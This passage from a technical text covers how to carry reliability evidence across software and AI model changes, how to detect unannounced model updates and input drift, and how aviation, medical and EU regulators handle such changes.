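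Judging only the disagreements can also save a lot of labelling. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence that the old version's pfd is at most 0.00005. The developers run both versions on 100,000 fresh demands drawn from the operational profile, and the versions disagree on 100. People judge those 100 and find no case where the old version was right and the new one wrong. The new version cannot have introduced a failure where the answers agree, so the assessor can be 95% confident that $q_-$ is at most 0.00003. Adding the two bounds, and the two 5% chances of error, gives 90% confidence that the new version's pfd is at most 0.00008. Showing this without the evidence from the old version would take about 29,000 judged tests without a failure.

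Comparing the new version's answers with the old version's saves work only if there is already a strong claim for the old version. The answers must also be in a form that a program can compare. Two replies from a billing assistant will usually differ in wording, so the program has to compare something like the amount owed. If the new version of a self-driving car's software makes a different decision, the car will then face situations that the recorded footage does not contain.

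### Carrying confidence from the old version to the new

Sometimes the assessor has good evidence about the old version and only a general reason to think the new one is no worse. Let $\gamma$ be the doubt that the old version met its bound and $\phi$ the belief that the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's. The new version can miss the bound only if the old one missed it or the new one is worse, so

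$$P(\text{new version meets the bound}) \ge \phi - \gamma$$

If the assessor is 95% sure that the old version met its bound and 80% sure that the new one is no worse, their confidence that the new version meets the bound should be at least $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$, however the two doubts are related. Assuming the doubts are independent would raise this only to 76%. The assessor's confidence may be higher, because a slightly worse version could still meet the bound.

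The guarantee weakens quickly when updates are frequent. If each update adds 5 percentage points of doubt, a 95% belief in the claim falls to 45% after ten updates unless someone collects new evidence.

Justifying $\phi$ takes most of the effort. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. Some changes support a high value. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger the safe action, the product should fail to act only on demands where it failed before. The stored corrections in the German Aerospace Center's collision-avoidance software have the same advantage, since each new entry changes one wrong answer and leaves the others alone. Retraining lacks this advantage, so developers who want credit for it need a record of how many earlier retrainings made the model worse, measured on representative tests.

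Using the assessor's beliefs about the old version's pfd as the starting point for testing the new one can be badly optimistic, even when the new version is certainly better and the old beliefs therefore look cautious. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be fault-free or to have a pfd of 0.1, and the new version is equally likely to be fault-free or to have a pfd of 0.0001. After 1,000 clean tests of the new version, an assessor who started from the old beliefs would be practically certain that it is fault-free, because a version with a pfd of 0.1 would almost certainly have failed. The correct probability is about 52%, because the improvement made any remaining faults harder to detect.

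Successful tests before a change can reduce the testing needed afterwards, but, surprisingly, a very large number of them can increase it. Salako and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case allowed by the stated beliefs, to a car that moves from one city to another. The company wants 95% confidence in fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, and starts with a 90% belief that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter. Without evidence from the first city, it would need 75.5 million miles without a fatal event in the second. If the company has a 95% belief that the second city is no more dangerous, fatality-free miles in the first can greatly reduce that number. But beyond some hundreds of millions of miles, further success in the first city increases the number needed in the second.

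This happens because the stated beliefs leave open the possibility that the car falls just short in the second city exactly when it is extremely safe in the first, and a very long clean record makes that case more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and say an assessor may need to state further evidence that rules it out.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call *unconditional improvement*. The assessor has the same belief $\phi$ that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true pfd. More clean operation of the old version then never lowers confidence in the new one. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence after $n$ clean tests of the new version approaches

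$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\phi)(1-p)^n}$$

where $p$ is the required bound and $\varepsilon$ the stricter target. With no new tests, this equals $\phi$, so even a perfect history can't guarantee more than the assessor's belief about the change. If $\phi$ is 80%, $p$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, reaching 95% takes about 15,600 clean tests of the new version. If $\phi$ is 90%, it takes about 7,500.

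For components that might be fault-free, *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends Strigini and Povyakalo's method to cover a change. It finds that experience from before the change can add substantially to confidence, especially while there is little experience after it, but that the benefit has limits and depends on how strong the analysis of the change is. By the same subtraction as before, an assessor who is 90% sure that the old version had no dangerous fault and 95% sure that the change added none can be at least 85% sure that the new version has none.

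### Detecting unannounced changes

These methods depend on the assessor knowing about the change, but a company that rents a language model may find that the supplier has replaced it. Zhao cites an early example. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

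The study also shows that the measured size of a change depends on the test. Its first version tested only prime numbers and reported a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. The June model called almost every number composite, so it failed nearly every question in that set and about half in a balanced one. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Those marks would count as a failure for a user who pasted the answer straight into a program, but not for one who read it on a screen.

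To detect a new model or platform, operators can put the same questions to the service every day. A set of 1,000 representative questions will almost certainly reveal a change that breaks 1% of demands, but has only about a 10% chance of revealing one that breaks 0.01%. To detect a change in the judge, operators can have it rescore stored conversations.

Operators can detect a shift in use by monitoring the inputs, without knowing whether the answers were right. The simplest method is to count how often each condition in the operational profile occurs. If 1% of approaches should be into a low sun, 10,000 approaches should include about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 140 would be hard to explain by chance if the approaches were independent. Since weather and season affect many approaches together, operators should compare counts from the same season.

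To look for conditions that nobody listed, which counting would miss, engineers can train a second classifier to distinguish recent inputs from those used in the assessment. If it does no better than guessing on inputs it has not seen, it has found no shift. If it does better, the inputs it most confidently labels as recent may show what is new, although the difference could be as harmless as a new image format. Neither method alone is sensitive enough to support a claim of very low pfd. A new condition that makes up one demand in 10,000 will barely affect either result, yet failures under that condition could account for the whole permitted failure rate.

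Waiting for failures is even slower. If the probability of failure on demand doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, a product with 10,000 demands a month will have about two failures a month instead of one, which isn't enough to prove that the probability has changed. A fleet with a million demands a month would have about 200 failures instead of 100, so the change would be easier to detect. Zhao proposes light monitoring between fuller test campaigns, with a new campaign after each material change.

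### How regulators treat change

Aviation authorities avoid the hardest case, a model that keeps learning in service, by requiring models to stay fixed. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will limit its first approvals to models that do not change after deployment. After a change of platform or development environment, EASA expects an impact analysis to determine which assurance objectives the applicant must reassess, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. For a change in use, EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

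The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. A manufacturer could, for example, plan to retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new type of scanner.

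The plan's acceptance test has to be large enough to support its target, and the plan should limit the number of attempts. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing and the developers try 20 such models on independent test sets, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial. In aviation, the Act takes effect through the sector's own rules, and EASA has proposed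 AI regulations in response.

A change can fall below this legal threshold and still invalidate a reliability claim. Retraining that a provider planned and documented may not need a new conformity assessment, but it produces a model whose pfd nobody has measured. A claim therefore needs its own, stricter list of changes that trigger reassessment, including any new weights, prompt or decision threshold.
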